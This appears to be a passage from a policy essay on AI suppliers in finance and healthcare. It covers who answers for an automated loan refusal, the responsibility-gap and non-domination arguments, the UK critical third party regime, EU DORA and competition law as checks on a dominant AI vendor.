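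When a bank refuses a loan, accountability has four parts: someone must answer for the refusal, give reasons for it, face a challenge to those reasons, and bear consequences if the challenge succeeds. Each part can exist without the rest. For example, an insurer that pays a complainant to drop a complaint bears a consequence without giving reasons.

Cooper and colleagues distinguish liability, which means compensating a victim, from accountability, which means answering for what one did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook the duty to answer. Even a compensation scheme that worked perfectly could pay a borrower without telling her why the bank had turned her down.

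### Tracing a refusal through the supply chain

Suppose the electrician who wanted €2,000 for her van pays herself each month from her business account. The bank's software labels those payments on her statements as transfers between accounts instead of income. It therefore calculates her income as €900 a month when she earns €2,400, and the bank refuses the loan.

| Party | What it did | What the electrician may be unable to get from it |
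|---|---|---|
| Bank employee | Confirmed the score | A different decision, if he may not override the score |
| Bank | Bought the product and set the cut-off | Full reasons, since it sees the score but not how the software labelled each payment |
| Application vendor | Designed the labels and calculated the score | A hearing, since its contract is with the bank |
| Model developer | Trained the foundation model that reads the statements | Anyone to answer her, since it doesn't know that she applied |
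| Cloud host | Ran the software | Nothing she needs, since it had no say in the decision |

Each party can truthfully point to another. The employee followed the score, the bank relied on the vendor's tests, the vendor relied on the model, and the developer never recommended its model for judging credit. The cloud host's silence is not a failure of accountability, because it only supplied computing power.

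The contracts along this chain limit how much of a loss can be passed back. Software suppliers often cap their liability at a year's fees. At €5 a loan and 5,000 loans a year, the cap would be €25,000. If the mislabelling made the bank refuse 300 good applicants and the bank owed each of them €500, it would owe €150,000 in total. It could recover at most a sixth of that from the vendor, even though the vendor was better placed to prevent the error.

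European law gives the electrician a way to reach the vendor. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that a bureau itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a lender relies on heavily. In February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that the person concerned can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a court or a data protection authority weigh that claim. Long supply chains therefore do not inevitably make the fourth premise true, although neither judgment concerned a foundation model developer.

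### When nobody seems to be to blame

Thompson (1980) described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. He thought the usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone collectively, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person's conduct helped cause the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses that conduct.

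*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017) shows that many familiar excuses fail when examined. If an official could be excused because someone else would have done the same, so could every other official, and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is also no excuse when it is negligent. To be responsible, an executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were likely. A bank that buys software to read the statements of self-employed people can expect it to misread some of them, so "we didn't know" is a weak defence.

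Thompson admits that the harm can still exceed anything the individuals did wrong. He proposes naming overseers in advance to find and correct defects in how an organisation works. If they neglect the job, everyone knows whom to blame. Overseers have to be independent and knowledgeable, but these requirements conflict because the people who know an organisation best have usually spent years inside it.

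In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability in computing: many hands, the habit of treating "bugs" as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of claiming strong ownership rights while disclaiming liability. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, think machine learning raises all four. They imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94 percent accuracy. It makes about 600 errors among 10,000 patients, and the developer can dismiss every one as expected, although people chose that error rate and decided to release the product. Vendors also cite trade secrets to keep auditors out, or blame the person who was supposed to supervise the system, as has happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. The employee who confirmed the electrician's refusal could easily be blamed in the same way. But Cooper and colleagues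 regard tracing harm through someone else's pre-trained model as a technical problem that engineers can solve.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, makes the more radical claim that sometimes nobody can justly be blamed for what a learning machine does. Ordinarily, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified and the manufacturer for one that doesn't, because people are responsible only for what they control, and the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. This arrangement doesn't fit a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this and the operator did not order it, so Matthias concludes that nobody had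 enough control to deserve the blame. He argues that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a *responsibility gap*.

This argument fits lending less well than it fits the lift. A bank normally tests one version of a credit model before using it, and the model needn't go on learning from each applicant. Control can also take forms other than control over single outputs. Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He dismisses error rates as an answer because a rate cannot guarantee what the machine will do on a given occasion. Yet a bank that uses a model knowing it will refuse 10 percent of good applicants has accepted those refusals, even if it cannot name the applicants beforehand.

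### Making the deploying institution answer

Legislators can close most of this gap without deciding who deserves blame, by holding the institution that uses a model responsible for whatever the model does. Cooper and colleagues defend strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, because it shifts the burden of bad luck from victims to those best placed to prevent the harm.

British regulators have taken a similar position. In a joint statement of 30 October 2026, the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and two other regulators said that an AI agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. According to Legal 500, the CMA adds in its guidance that using an outside supplier does not transfer that responsibility.

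Britain goes further by making individuals answerable. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager in charge of that area, but it must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. This is close to what Thompson proposed, because the responsible person is identified before anything goes wrong. The FCA has ruled out new regulations for AI and relies instead on this regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. In October 2026 it confirmed that senior managers are personally accountable for AI systems. It also found that many firms still invest too little in governance and that some add it only after deployment,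 according to The Paypers.

An outsourcing failure that did not involve AI shows how the regime treats a manager who relied on a supplier. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform built by the IT company SABIS. After the move, many of the bank's 5.2 million customers had trouble reaching their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure the bank supervised SABIS properly. He had not obtained enough assurance that SABIS was ready. A bank's manager therefore cannot simply blame the supplier. But SABIS belonged to TSB's parent company, so a manager could demand far more from it than from Microsoft or OpenAI.

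The regime also works one firm at a time. If ten banks depend on one supplier, ten managers may each have taken reasonable steps, but none of them is responsible for the shared dependence. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), which the regulator's board commissioned from one of its executive directors, recommended stronger coordination and oversight across the system. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026), in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, interpret the review as concluding that supervision cannot remain firm by firm. According to CMS's *The Mills Review* (2026), the review still considered the existing framework broadly sound, but expected strain as AI becomes more autonomous. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) expects the senior managers' rules to stay as they are, with some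 clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI.

None of this helps when there is no deploying institution to hold accountable. Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot how to invest £10,000 and follows its advice has no recourse if the advice was bad. The FCA reported in October that four in five less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 had used AI to help them invest, while only 40 percent of consumers recognised that they would have no recourse. It wants AI providers to add clear disclaimers, which would warn people about this but would not make anyone accountable to them. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee that tools offering general information rather than individual recommendations currently fall entirely outside regulation. He thought the boundary might eventually have to move but left that question to Parliament.

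Newspapers and friends also give financial tips without recourse, but a chatbot can tailor its answer to the debts, income and plans a user describes, which makes it look much more like a regulated adviser. This is the clearest case in British finance where the first part of accountability is missing. The gap arose from where legislators drew the regulatory boundary, so they can redraw it.

### Giving reasons for a decision the bank cannot inspect

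In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected credit applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must normally notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and it cannot explain a refusal by saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance that a lender cannot justify withholding the specific reasons by saying its algorithm is too complex or opaque to explain.

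A bank using a traditional scorecard can find the reasons with simple arithmetic. The regulation's official commentary allows it, for example, to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants. Suppose the average applicant gets 60 points for steady income and 40 for length of time with the bank, while the electrician gets 25 and 35. She is 35 points behind on income and 5 behind on time with the bank, so the bank gives irregular income as the main reason.

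A bank that receives only a total score from its vendor could change one input at a time to see when a refusal becomes an approval, but this test can miss reasons that overlap. Suppose the model refuses everyone with irregular income and also everyone who joined the bank less than two years ago, and the electrician falls into both groups. Changing either fact alone leaves her refused, so the bank would find no reason when there are two. The official who says someone else would have done it anyway makes the same mistake. The bank would have to test combinations, and a model with 50 inputs has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. A computer can work through them, but only if the vendor lets the bank send that many test cases.

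Vendors of credit scores often send reason codes with the score. The bank can formally comply with the rule by passing on an explanation it has limited means of checking. The British survey found that firms already rely heavily on vendors' assurances about the systems they buy.

The American rule also gives a rejected loan applicant little opportunity to challenge the decision. The lender has to name the factor behind the refusal but need not explain why it counts against her. She can dispute errors in her credit report and sue if she suspects discrimination, but she has no general right to have someone reconsider a refusal that looks sound.

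A bank can therefore meet only some of its duties over a model it can't inspect. It can compensate customers without understanding the model. It can also check outcomes, an approach several participants in the Bank of England roundtables favoured. For example, it can compare refusal rates for employed and self-employed applicants who later repay other loans equally well. But unless the vendor cooperates, the bank can't verify the reasons in an individual case or correct how the software labels payments.

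If the vendor refuses, a bank with a good alternative can obtain the right to run tests by threatening to stop using the product. A bank that needs two years to switch remains responsible for errors it cannot fix. The vendor could fix them but is accountable only to those it has contracts with. This responsibility gap differs from Matthias's because it comes from bargaining power and would exist even if the model were perfectly predictable. The bank still bears some blame because it signed the contract. Some roundtable participants suggested that the Bank of England bring financial and technology companies together to agree minimum standards for AI providers, which could help the banks with the least bargaining power. Governments can also regulate the suppliers directly.

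These duties concern decisions about individuals. They would not apply in the version of the electrician's story where the supplier raises its price to €70 a loan, because nobody has to explain to a borrower what one company charges another. Regulation B's sample notice has an option for lenders that grant nobody credit on the terms requested. The electrician's bank could truthfully tick that option without telling her anything about the supplier.

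### Power that has injured nobody

Some philosophers think this sort of power is objectionable even before anyone uses it. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kindly master is plainly unfree, even if the master never gives an unwelcome order. The slave lives as he likes only with the master's permission, and has good reason to keep the master in a good mood. Pettit therefore rejects the common view that freedom is the absence of interference, which implies that the slave is free for as long as the kindness lasts.

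Pettit therefore defines freedom as *non-domination*. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices that the other is in a position to make, so a master who never interferes still dominates. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the interests of the people affected. A tax authority interferes with everyone, but Pettit does not count this as domination if laws, courts and elections control the authority.

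Seth Lazar, a philosopher and co-author of the AI Power Disparity Index, applies related ideas to algorithms. As Kim and colleagues summarise his view, algorithmic systems give technology companies power over the public, shape how their users relate to one another, and change the wider structure of society. Lazar holds that such power must be justified in its purpose, in how it is exercised, and in who holds it. An accurate credit model helps to justify the purpose, and published rules and appeals help to justify how the power is exercised. But good results alone cannot show that one private company is the right body to set the terms of credit for a whole country.

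Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman made a narrower argument in 2022. They argue that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but applicants have no right to have him pursue his own interests efficiently. If he discriminates by race or breaks a promise, they can complain about that, but not about the arbitrariness itself. When most employers or lenders use the same rule, however, the people it excludes are shut out of an important part of life, and an exclusion that severe needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, and even a rule that makes money for lenders may not be sufficiently justified.

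Creel and Hellman therefore want governments to break up algorithmic monopolies. They also suggest adding randomness to decisions, because rival companies that train on the same data may reject the same people. Their claim is easier to test than Pettit's because it applies only when people are actually excluded, and researchers could in principle count those people. For the same reason, it gives no grounds for objecting to a powerful supplier that has excluded nobody.

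### A benevolent sole supplier

Suppose that one company has supplied the credit model for every lender in a country for twenty years. It charges only its costs, explains every score and corrects mistakes within a day, and its scores have never shut a creditworthy person out of the market. Its contract lets it change the price or the model at thirty days' notice, while a lender would need two years to replace the model. The company has never used this clause to anyone's disadvantage.

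If only interference matters, there is nothing to object to, and Creel and Hellman's argument applies to nobody here. Lazar would still ask why this company should have the position. On Pettit's account, the company dominates the lenders, because they get fair terms only because it chooses to offer them. It arguably dominates borrowers too, since it could end small loans across the country by raising its price.

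Safeguards could be added without changing the scores, the price or the company. A regulator would have to approve price rises, lenders would hold a copy of the model that they could run if the company withdrew it, and an independent panel would hear complaints. Every borrower would still get the same decision as before, so anyone who prefers this arrangement needs a reason other than past harm.

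One explanation is the risk that the founder dies and a greedier owner takes over. If the chance of that is 2 percent a year, the chance within twenty years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. On this reading, "domination" is shorthand for harm that may come later, and the safeguards work like insurance. Pettit makes the stronger claim that the arrangement would be objectionable even if abuse were certain never to occur, because the lenders would still depend on another's will and might adapt their behaviour to it. For example, an analyst at one of the banks might tone down a critical report about the supplier even though the supplier had never threatened anyone.

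The argument from risk is enough for most policy questions, and it doesn't require anyone to accept a disputed theory of freedom. It does require an estimate of how likely abuse is, and the evidence from finance is little help because it includes no documented case of an AI supplier exploiting banks' dependence to raise prices. The stronger claim doesn't need that estimate, but it doesn't indicate how much a country should pay to remove a power that might never do any damage. Under either argument, the benevolent supplier passes the perfect-remedy test, because product liability cannot provide a remedy when nobody has been injured.

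### Exit, electricity companies and loan officers

A defender of markets can reply that exit already checks private power, because a supplier whose customers can leave has to take account of their interests, as Pettit asks. In *Exit Left* (2017), the political theorist Robert Taylor argues from within Pettit's tradition that competition can protect people from domination as effectively as voting or regulation can. The reply succeeds where exit is easy, so it is stronger for model developers than for cloud firms. A borrower can change banks, but if every bank buys the same model, she cannot get away from its supplier by doing so.

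Critics also object that the concept counts too many kinds of power as objectionable. It would cover an electricity company that could cut off power to every hospital in a city, and also a village's only bakery, which has some power over what residents eat. Thomas Simpson made a stronger form of this objection in 2017, arguing that any sufficiently large group of people could combine to interfere with anyone, so no safeguards could make a person free in Pettit's sense.

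The best response is to treat domination as a matter of degree. A million strangers would have to organise before they could interfere with the electrician, whereas a supplier's board could decide to do so in one meeting. An electricity company that must serve every customer at a regulated price is important but has little discretion. However, this response weakens the case that the risk is distinct. If safeguards like those that already bind electricity companies would remove most of the domination, the objection is to unregulated suppliers rather than to AI, and someone who doubts that the risk is distinct can accept it.

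The people whom AI replaces were not fully accountable either. A loan officer could refuse someone because of her accent, sincerely deny it and leave no record. The American Philosophical Association's blog (2023) points out that computer systems often repeat such prejudices because they learn from decisions that biased people made. But researchers can measure a model's prejudice by sending it the same application a thousand times with only the surname changed, which nobody can do with a loan officer. Masley argues in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that problems with a large company's software are easier to identify than problems with people, that the company is easier to put under pressure, and that the software is easier to reprogram.

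Masley makes a strong case on reasons and correction, supported by the repair of the American algorithm that had ranked Black patients as less in need of care. However, his example of a company under pressure is OpenAI, whose chatbot is famous. Most borrowers do not know who makes their bank's scoring model, so they cannot shame the maker into changing it. Only people with the owner's permission can easily examine a model. The loan officers also had different faults, so an applicant whom one disliked could try another.

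Much of this argument would hold without AI. The benevolent supplier could be a credit bureau without competitors, and Pettit's example predates computers by thousands of years. Jonathan Hall, then about to leave the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, made a similar point about AI agents in November 2026. He argued that delegating work to an agent whose aims may differ from one's own is an old problem, which calls for good governance and compliance with existing rules more than for new rules.

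AI lets a supplier use its position more directly. A head office that wanted its branches to stop lending to the self-employed once had to persuade hundreds of loan officers, some of whom would have ignored the instruction or warned a customer. With a shared model, the supplier can change one threshold overnight and alter the decisions of every lender that has not set its own. If the lenders cannot examine the new version, they may find out only months later, when someone notices that self-employed applicants have stopped getting loans.

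## Supplier oversight and competition law

The argument's fifth premise is that the remedies for ordinary technological harm do not repair the harm a dominant AI supplier can cause. That is true of product liability, which gives a bank no way to contest a price rise. But British and European regulators now supervise some suppliers directly, and competition authorities can act against a company that abuses a dominant position. Whether existing law covers the risk, as the sceptics claim, depends on the scope of these powers.

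### The British regime for critical third parties

According to HM Treasury (2024), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in 2021 that banks' growing reliance on a few cloud firms and other providers could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw those providers directly. Parliament created the critical third party regime in 2023, and the Treasury designated the first suppliers in July 2026, about five years after the warning.

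The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, Section 18* (2023) allows the Treasury to designate a supplier only if it thinks that a failure or disruption "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". The Treasury must consider how much essential activities depend on the supplier's services, and the number and types of firms that use them. It does not have to consider market share, prices or profits. So a company with several rivals might qualify if enough banks ran their payments on it, while a monopolist probably would not if banks could do without its product for a month.

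Once the Treasury has designated a supplier, the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can write rules for it, demand documents, commission expert reports and open investigations. They can also direct it to do something or to stop. If it breaks the rules, they can criticise it publicly, or restrict or ban the services it provides to financial firms.

The ban is hardest to use against the most important suppliers. A regulator may impose it only if satisfied that it won't threaten financial stability, but the Treasury designated the supplier because an interruption to its services could threaten that stability. A narrower measure, such as a ban on taking new customers, would be easier to justify. Banks also can't use the Act's general right to sue for damages when a designated supplier breaks these rules, so they have to rely on their contracts.

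The rules that the Bank of England (2024) and the other two regulators issued mostly concern keeping services running, and have no chapter on prices. A supplier must map the people, technology and subcontractors behind each *systemic service*, meaning one whose failure could threaten the financial system. It must decide how much disruption to that service is tolerable, test whether it could stay within that limit, and rehearse its response with a sample of customers.

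This restriction is partly the regulators' own choice. Section 18 lets each regulator issue directions that advance any of its objectives, which for the FCA include effective competition in financial services. On that wording, the FCA might try to reverse a supplier's price rise that was driving small lenders out of business. But the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) limits oversight to the resilience of the services that designated suppliers provide to UK financial firms. A supplier could challenge a direction on price before a tribunal, and it is unclear who would win.

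### Nine designated suppliers and no specialist AI developer

The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK, according to the Treasury's press release, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reported five more on 17 November: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. BlackRock runs Aladdin, a platform that other financial institutions use to manage investments. This second group also includes payments technology (The Paypers, 2026). The government expects the total to remain small.

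None of the nine designated suppliers is mainly a developer of foundation models, and the Treasury is not known to have designated one since. Microsoft, Google and Amazon do develop models, but regulators oversee only these companies' systemic services, so Google's designation doesn't automatically bring its models under supervision.

A developer can come under the rules indirectly. A designated supplier must take reasonable steps to ensure that subcontractors essential to a systemic service cooperate with the regulators and give them information. If banks used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud for such a service, OpenAI might count as an essential subcontractor. A bank that bought the same model directly from OpenAI would not have even this indirect protection.

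In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that by the end of the year the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers for direct oversight, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). It also asked for AI-specific stress tests and for FCA guidance on how consumer protection and senior managers' duties apply to AI. The committee was concerned that British firms were "overly reliant" on a few American technology companies, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026).

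The official replies defended the existing approach. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Treasury's position was that firms already had to manage technology risks, and it expected to make its first designations that year. The FCA pointed to its existing rules on consumers and senior managers. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected the committee's charge that the Bank of England was taking a "wait and see" approach. She wrote that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability, but she thought financial firms had not yet adopted generative AI or agents in a way that would present systemic risk.

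Her last point may explain why no specialist AI developer is on the list. The test depends on what would happen if the service failed, and much of the AI in British finance is still used for minor tasks. After the July designations, the committee said the government might need to add specific AI firms as their use grew, according to Mondaq (2026).

Waiting to designate a supplier is risky because designation takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*. OpenAI proposed to give Cursor eleven weeks' notice before cutting off its models. A developer that gave banks the same notice could cut them off before the Treasury had finished designating it.

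### The European and South African approaches

The British regime resembles the one in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), as The National Law Review (2026) points out. In November 2025 the three European financial supervisory authorities designated 19 providers. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names several of them, including IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group and the telecoms company Orange. This list has no specialist foundation model developer either.

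DORA deals more directly with dependence. When the authorities decide whether a supplier is critical, they must consider whether banks have real alternatives and how hard it would be to switch. If it is critical, one of the three authorities becomes its lead overseer and can inspect premises, demand information and issue recommendations. A supplier that refuses to provide information can face a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with annual sales of €200 billion, that comes to about €5.5 million a day, or nearly €1 billion over six months.

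The overseer can't fine a supplier merely for ignoring a recommendation. If a supplier does ignore one, national supervisors may, as a last resort, order banks to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts. Such an order would hurt the banks as well as the supplier, especially where the banks had no substitute.

Another EU law, the Data Act, is meant to reduce the cost of switching cloud providers. Since September 2025 it has capped the notice a customer must give at two months, and from January 2027 providers may no longer charge for the switch. A bank would still have to test a new credit model before using it, which may cost more than moving its files.

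On 1 December 2026, South African regulators published a discussion paper that raised the idea of a category for "systemically important AI service providers", modelled on the one for systemically important financial institutions, according to Head Topics' *SA Regulators Probe AI Vendor Concentration Risks in Finance*. They want to know what would happen if many institutions depended on the same vendor, data pipeline or model architecture. Two vendors can sell products with the same architecture, so the inquiry could cover errors shared across vendors as well as outages at one company. The paper is open for comment until 26 February 2027 and creates no duties.

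The proposal comes closer than the British regime to meeting Schwab and colleagues' criterion that the systemic risk must come from the AI and not just from market structure. But the regulators' cautionary example is the CrowdStrike outage, which AI did not cause.

All three approaches let, or would let, regulators supervise a shared supplier before anything goes wrong, which weakens the claim that it is just another vendor whose product might be faulty. However, they adapt tools from financial supervision, which usually focuses on whether a service will survive a shock. A supplier that never has an outage could meet nearly all of the British rules while using its customers' dependence to charge them high prices.

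### What competition law can and cannot prevent

Merger control can stop a dominant position from forming. In 2022 the US Justice Department sued to block UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, from buying Change Healthcare, partly because UnitedHealth would gain access to data about rival insurers. A judge allowed the deal on condition that Change sell off one of its products. Seventeen months later, criminals shut down Change's systems. Blocking the merger would have kept UnitedHealth from owning Change, but Change would still have processed a large share of American claims.

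Companies can also gain influence without a merger. In March 2025 Britain's competition authority, the CMA, decided it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under the merger rules, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not acquired control. Merger rules also do not apply to a supplier that grows by winning customers.

Competition law also forbids a dominant company from shutting out its rivals, for example by penalising customers who buy elsewhere, as Texas accuses Epic of doing. Refusing to deal is harder to challenge because companies are normally free to choose their customers. In *Bronner* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper publisher did not have to open its home-delivery network to a smaller rival, since the rival had other ways to reach readers. The court applied a less strict test in 2025, when it ruled on Google's refusal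 to let a vehicle-charging app work with Android Auto. It held that such a refusal can be unlawful even if the app could survive without the platform, provided that the owner designed the platform for others to use. Model developers also invite other firms to build on their APIs, so the ruling may help an application vendor that a dominant developer cuts off.

Dominance itself is lawful. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court said that charging monopoly prices is "not only not unlawful" but an important part of a free market, because the prospect of such profits encourages companies to innovate. American antitrust law therefore gives a hospital no remedy if the only good supplier wins its position fairly and then doubles its price.

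European and British law forbids dominant companies from charging unfair prices, but authorities have mostly pursued extreme cases. In 2021 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority fined drug companies more than £260 million, partly because the NHS had paid up to £88 for a pack of hydrocortisone tablets that cost 70p in 2008. The investigation took five years, and appeals followed.

Britain has since given the CMA a broader tool. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 allows it to designate a large company with entrenched power in a digital market and require it to trade on fair terms, without first proving any abuse. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power in cloud services and recommended that the authority consider designating them. This is good evidence for the sceptics, because designation would concern power and not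 just continuity. Designation wouldn't help against a specialist vendor that dominates a small market, since only companies with a turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK can be designated.

### Two views of antitrust in healthcare

Economists disagree about whether American competition law does too little in healthcare or too much. Pauly and Tao (2026), presenting *Kindling Hospital Competition to Control Costs* in October 2026, described almost all antitrust work on hospitals as a "rear guard battle", arguing that at best it stops monopolies from getting worse and leaves existing ones in place. They assumed that a city needs four hospitals for adequate competition, which gives a Herfindahl–Hirschman Index of 2,500 (4 × 25²) if the hospitals have equal shares. By their count, 71 percent of Americans live in metropolitan areas large enough to support four hospitals, yet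 in 42 percent of these cases the index is above 2,500. They suggested that states could encourage "maverick" competitors and publicise hospitals with low prices.

At the same conference, the health economist James Robinson was sceptical of antitrust policy. He accepted that it can help in some near-monopolies but called proposals to break up the largest companies "madness". He argued that most healthcare markets are *contestable*, meaning that high profits attract new competitors, such as hospital chains from other regions, telemedicine firms or Amazon. He also argued that large organisations spread good methods faster than small practices can, and that the prospect of a temporary monopoly encourages companies to innovate.

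The main question is how long a monopoly lasts, as Robinson recognised when he asked what makes it temporary. His argument fits AI scribes fairly well, because startups can enter that market and hospitals can try several products. It fits the underlying record system less well, because a hospital may need years to replace it. Both presentations were mainly about the companies that provide or pay for care, so they are only indirect evidence about AI suppliers.

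### A price rise, a changed model and a withdrawal

Suppose most British lenders buy their credit scores from one AI company. The company doubles its price. A year later it replaces the model with two weeks' notice, and the year after that it announces it will leave Britain in three months.

| Supplier's action | Financial regulators, if the supplier is designated | Financial regulators, if it isn't | CMA |
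|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles its price | Have no rule on price, and a direction would be legally uncertain | Have no power over the supplier | Can investigate an unfair price, or regulate terms if the company is large enough |
| Changes the model | Can enforce the duty to test changes, and can order a delay | Can only require lenders to manage the change | Can act if the change shuts out a rival |
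| Leaves | Can enforce an orderly exit, and can order the supplier to stay for a time | Can only require lenders to use their exit plans | Can rarely act if the supplier leaves every customer |

At the first step, delay is the main problem. If the price of an application doubled from £5, a lender with 200,000 applications a year would pay an extra £1 million annually. If the CMA took five years to reach a decision, as in the hydrocortisone case, the lender would have lost £5 million by then. Any fine would go to the government, and the lender would have to claim its losses separately. A price that had only doubled also might not be unlawful.

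At the second step, designated suppliers must assess, test and approve a change before introducing it, and give customers enough information to manage their risks. The rules set no minimum notice period and don't require customers' consent. They define disruption to include a decline in quality or a service that doesn't perform as intended, so a new model that scored people badly by mistake could count as an incident if the effect was serious. A model that the supplier had deliberately made stricter probably wouldn't count.

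Poor scores may also go unnoticed. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that controls built to detect outages will show a model as healthy as long as it responds, even when its answers are getting worse. He suggests that firms decide in advance how much error counts as a failure, check the model against cases with known answers, and keep enough trained staff to work without it. The paper does not test this method on real firms. Shelby also concedes that checking is much harder when a bank uses the model through an outside supplier's interface and the version can change without notice.

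At the third step, a designated supplier must help transfer the service and return its customers' assets. A lender would get its loan records back, but it may not get the version of the model that the supplier adapted for it. The regulators could order the supplier to continue the service for a while, and the Act protects the supplier from damages claims for obeying an order meant to reduce a threat to stability. But the order would be hard to enforce if the supplier had no assets in Britain, and it would not help if the supplier had run out of money.

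The self-employed borrower who can no longer get a loan has no claim under any of these powers. The regulators might help her indirectly by keeping the service running, but the supplier has no duty to keep small loans affordable.

### Whether hospitals have similar protection

Hospitals have no close equivalent to the financial regime. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services, including companies that provide diagnostic tests to the NHS. This would extend supplier designation beyond finance, but the bill's duties concern security and incidents, not price or access.

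An American radiology department has more protection from sudden changes to its AI than a British lender with an undesignated supplier. A company that sells AI for reading scans normally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration before it changes the product significantly, unless the agency has already approved a plan for such changes. This requirement applies only to software that counts as a medical device, which usually excludes AI scribes and insurers' coverage tools.

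In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 also bars developers of certified health software from interfering unreasonably with access to electronic health information, and the government can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The nearest British rule for designated suppliers protects customers' access to their data only when a service ends. However, the American act allows reasonable fees and doesn't require a record vendor to keep serving a hospital.

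If an American hospital's AI supplier doubled its price or left the market, the hospital would therefore depend mainly on its contract for protection. An NHS hospital might be better protected against price increases, because the health service can negotiate national agreements that few suppliers would want to lose.

### Whether oversight protects incumbents

One objection to supervising suppliers is that it can make the largest ones harder to displace. If compliance costs £5 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with sales of £5 billion but 10 percent for one with sales of £50 million. Banks may also prefer a designated supplier to a newcomer because they treat designation as a mark of quality or expect the government to rescue the supplier.

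The cost argument is weak against the current British regime because only designated suppliers pay for their own compliance. A startup has no such duties until the Treasury decides that its failure would threaten the system. The regulators also say that designation is not authorisation, though a cautious bank may still be reassured that someone inspects its supplier. The duty to prepare for an orderly transfer could help newcomers by making it easier for customers to leave an incumbent.

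The objection is stronger against rules that cover the whole supply chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation should cover the developers and integrators behind a bank's AI, because the bank may not know about risks that arose earlier in the chain. Each company's duties would depend on its contribution to the risk, its knowledge and its control, while the bank would remain primarily responsible. This would extend oversight to developers too small or too new to threaten financial stability, but they are also the least able to afford the cost, which Microsoft, the funder of the research, could easily afford.

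Regulators could test the objection by comparing how often banks leave designated suppliers with how often they leave similar suppliers that are not designated. The comparison will take several years because the first British designations date only from July 2026, and a bank may need more time than has passed since then to leave a cloud provider.

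## From dominance in one sector to concentrated power across society

An AI supplier that dominated credit scoring could keep a whole country's small borrowers from getting loans, but it would not govern that country. Some writers on AI governance worry about a much larger danger, in which a few people use AI to gain lasting control over nearly everyone else. The two concerns share some mechanisms, but a bank's dependence on its supplier would be an early stage of the larger danger only if the supplier went on to extend its power far beyond finance or healthcare. Some routes to extreme concentration of power do not depend on either sector.

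### What makes a concentration of power extreme

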